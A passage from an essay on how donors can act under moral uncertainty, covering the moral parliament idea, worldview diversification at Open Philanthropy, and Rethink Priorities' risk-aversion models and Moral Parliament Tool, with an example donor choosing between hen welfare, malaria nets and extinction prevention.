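The simplest alternative is to act on whichever theory seems most likely. But a donor who is 40 per cent confident in contractualism and 30 per cent confident in each of two almost identical kinds of utilitarianism would then act on contractualism, even though she is 60 per cent confident that some kind of utilitarianism is right.

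In 2009 Bostrom described an imaginary parliament, an idea he had been developing with Ord. Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely the decision-maker thinks it is to be true, and the delegates bargain and vote. If 60 delegates care mainly about people alive now, 25 about the distant future and 15 about animals, the 15 can't pass anything alone, but they can support another group's budget in return for funding for hen welfare. To stop the 60 from outvoting everyone, the delegates negotiate as if each proposal's chance of winning were equal to its share of the votes. Delegates can't gain seats by claiming that more is at stake, so the parliament offers some protection against fanaticism.

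It also leaves a great deal open. Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt tried to make the idea precise using bargaining theory. Their results depend on what happens if the delegates fail to agree, and it isn't obvious what that means inside one person's head. They did not find bargaining clearly better than maximising expected choiceworthiness.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has used a more practical version, which it calls worldview diversification. Holden Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that it would put substantial money behind each worldview it found plausible, instead of giving everything to the one with the highest expected value. In 2018 he described dividing the money among longtermist work, work for people alive now and work for animals alive now, and expected longtermist causes to receive at least half. Each share would then go wherever it did the most good by its own worldview's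 standards.

He gave several reasons. A very large funder can run out of good opportunities in any one field, so the next million does more good elsewhere. Having staff in several fields also makes it easier to change course. And if the advocates of each worldview had to reach an agreement before knowing which of them would control the money, they might all prefer a guaranteed share.

The first of these reasons doesn't need any special treatment of moral uncertainty, because someone who maximised expected value would also move on to another cause when returns fell. It hardly applies to the cellist, since her $4,000 won't exhaust the opportunities in any field. She would have to rely on the agreement, and the shares it sets depend on how she counts worldviews. If she separates concern for hens from concern for fish, animals might get two shares instead of one. A fixed division can also be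 wasteful. If the animal budget could prevent a hundred times as much suffering per dollar as the human one, even by the standards of someone who cares mostly about people, she has a strong reason to move money from the human budget to the animal one. Karnofsky partly allowed for this by favouring extra money for opportunities that were exceptionally good by one worldview's standards.

Rethink Priorities has built models that let donors see how their grants would change with their beliefs. In a 2023 analysis, Laura Duffy found that campaigns for cage-free hens did well under nearly every kind and level of risk aversion she tried. Using the organisation's welfare ranges, she estimated that the campaigns prevented more than ten times as much suffering per dollar as malaria nets. The results for preventing extinction varied much more. A donor who mainly wanted to avoid the worst outcomes could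 have more reason to support it, but one who wanted to be confident of making a difference had less.

Hayley Clatterbuck found a similar division in her work for Rethink Priorities on animals that may not be sentient. Maximising expected value favours helping very numerous animals such as shrimp. A donor who is anxious to avoid the worst outcomes should favour them even more, because the worst possibility is that billions of shrimp are suffering. A donor who is more afraid of wasting money on animals that feel nothing should help people or chickens instead.

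Changes in moral credence also matter, for instance when a donor moves towards contractualism, which Rethink Priorities thinks favours nets over preventing extinction. In 2024 the organisation released a Moral Parliament Tool, in which users choose how many delegates each worldview has, score a set of projects and pick a rule for dividing the money. Its researchers found that the choice of rule could matter as much as the delegates. In the hen example, a donor who maximises expected choiceworthiness switches from medicine to the campaign once her credence in equal concern for hens passes 12 per cent. If she follows the theory she finds most likely, she switches at 50 per cent, and if she divides her budget in proportion to her credences, every change of mind moves some of the money. If she is unsure which rule to use, and averages their results according to the probability she gives each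 rule, she is back to maximising expected value.
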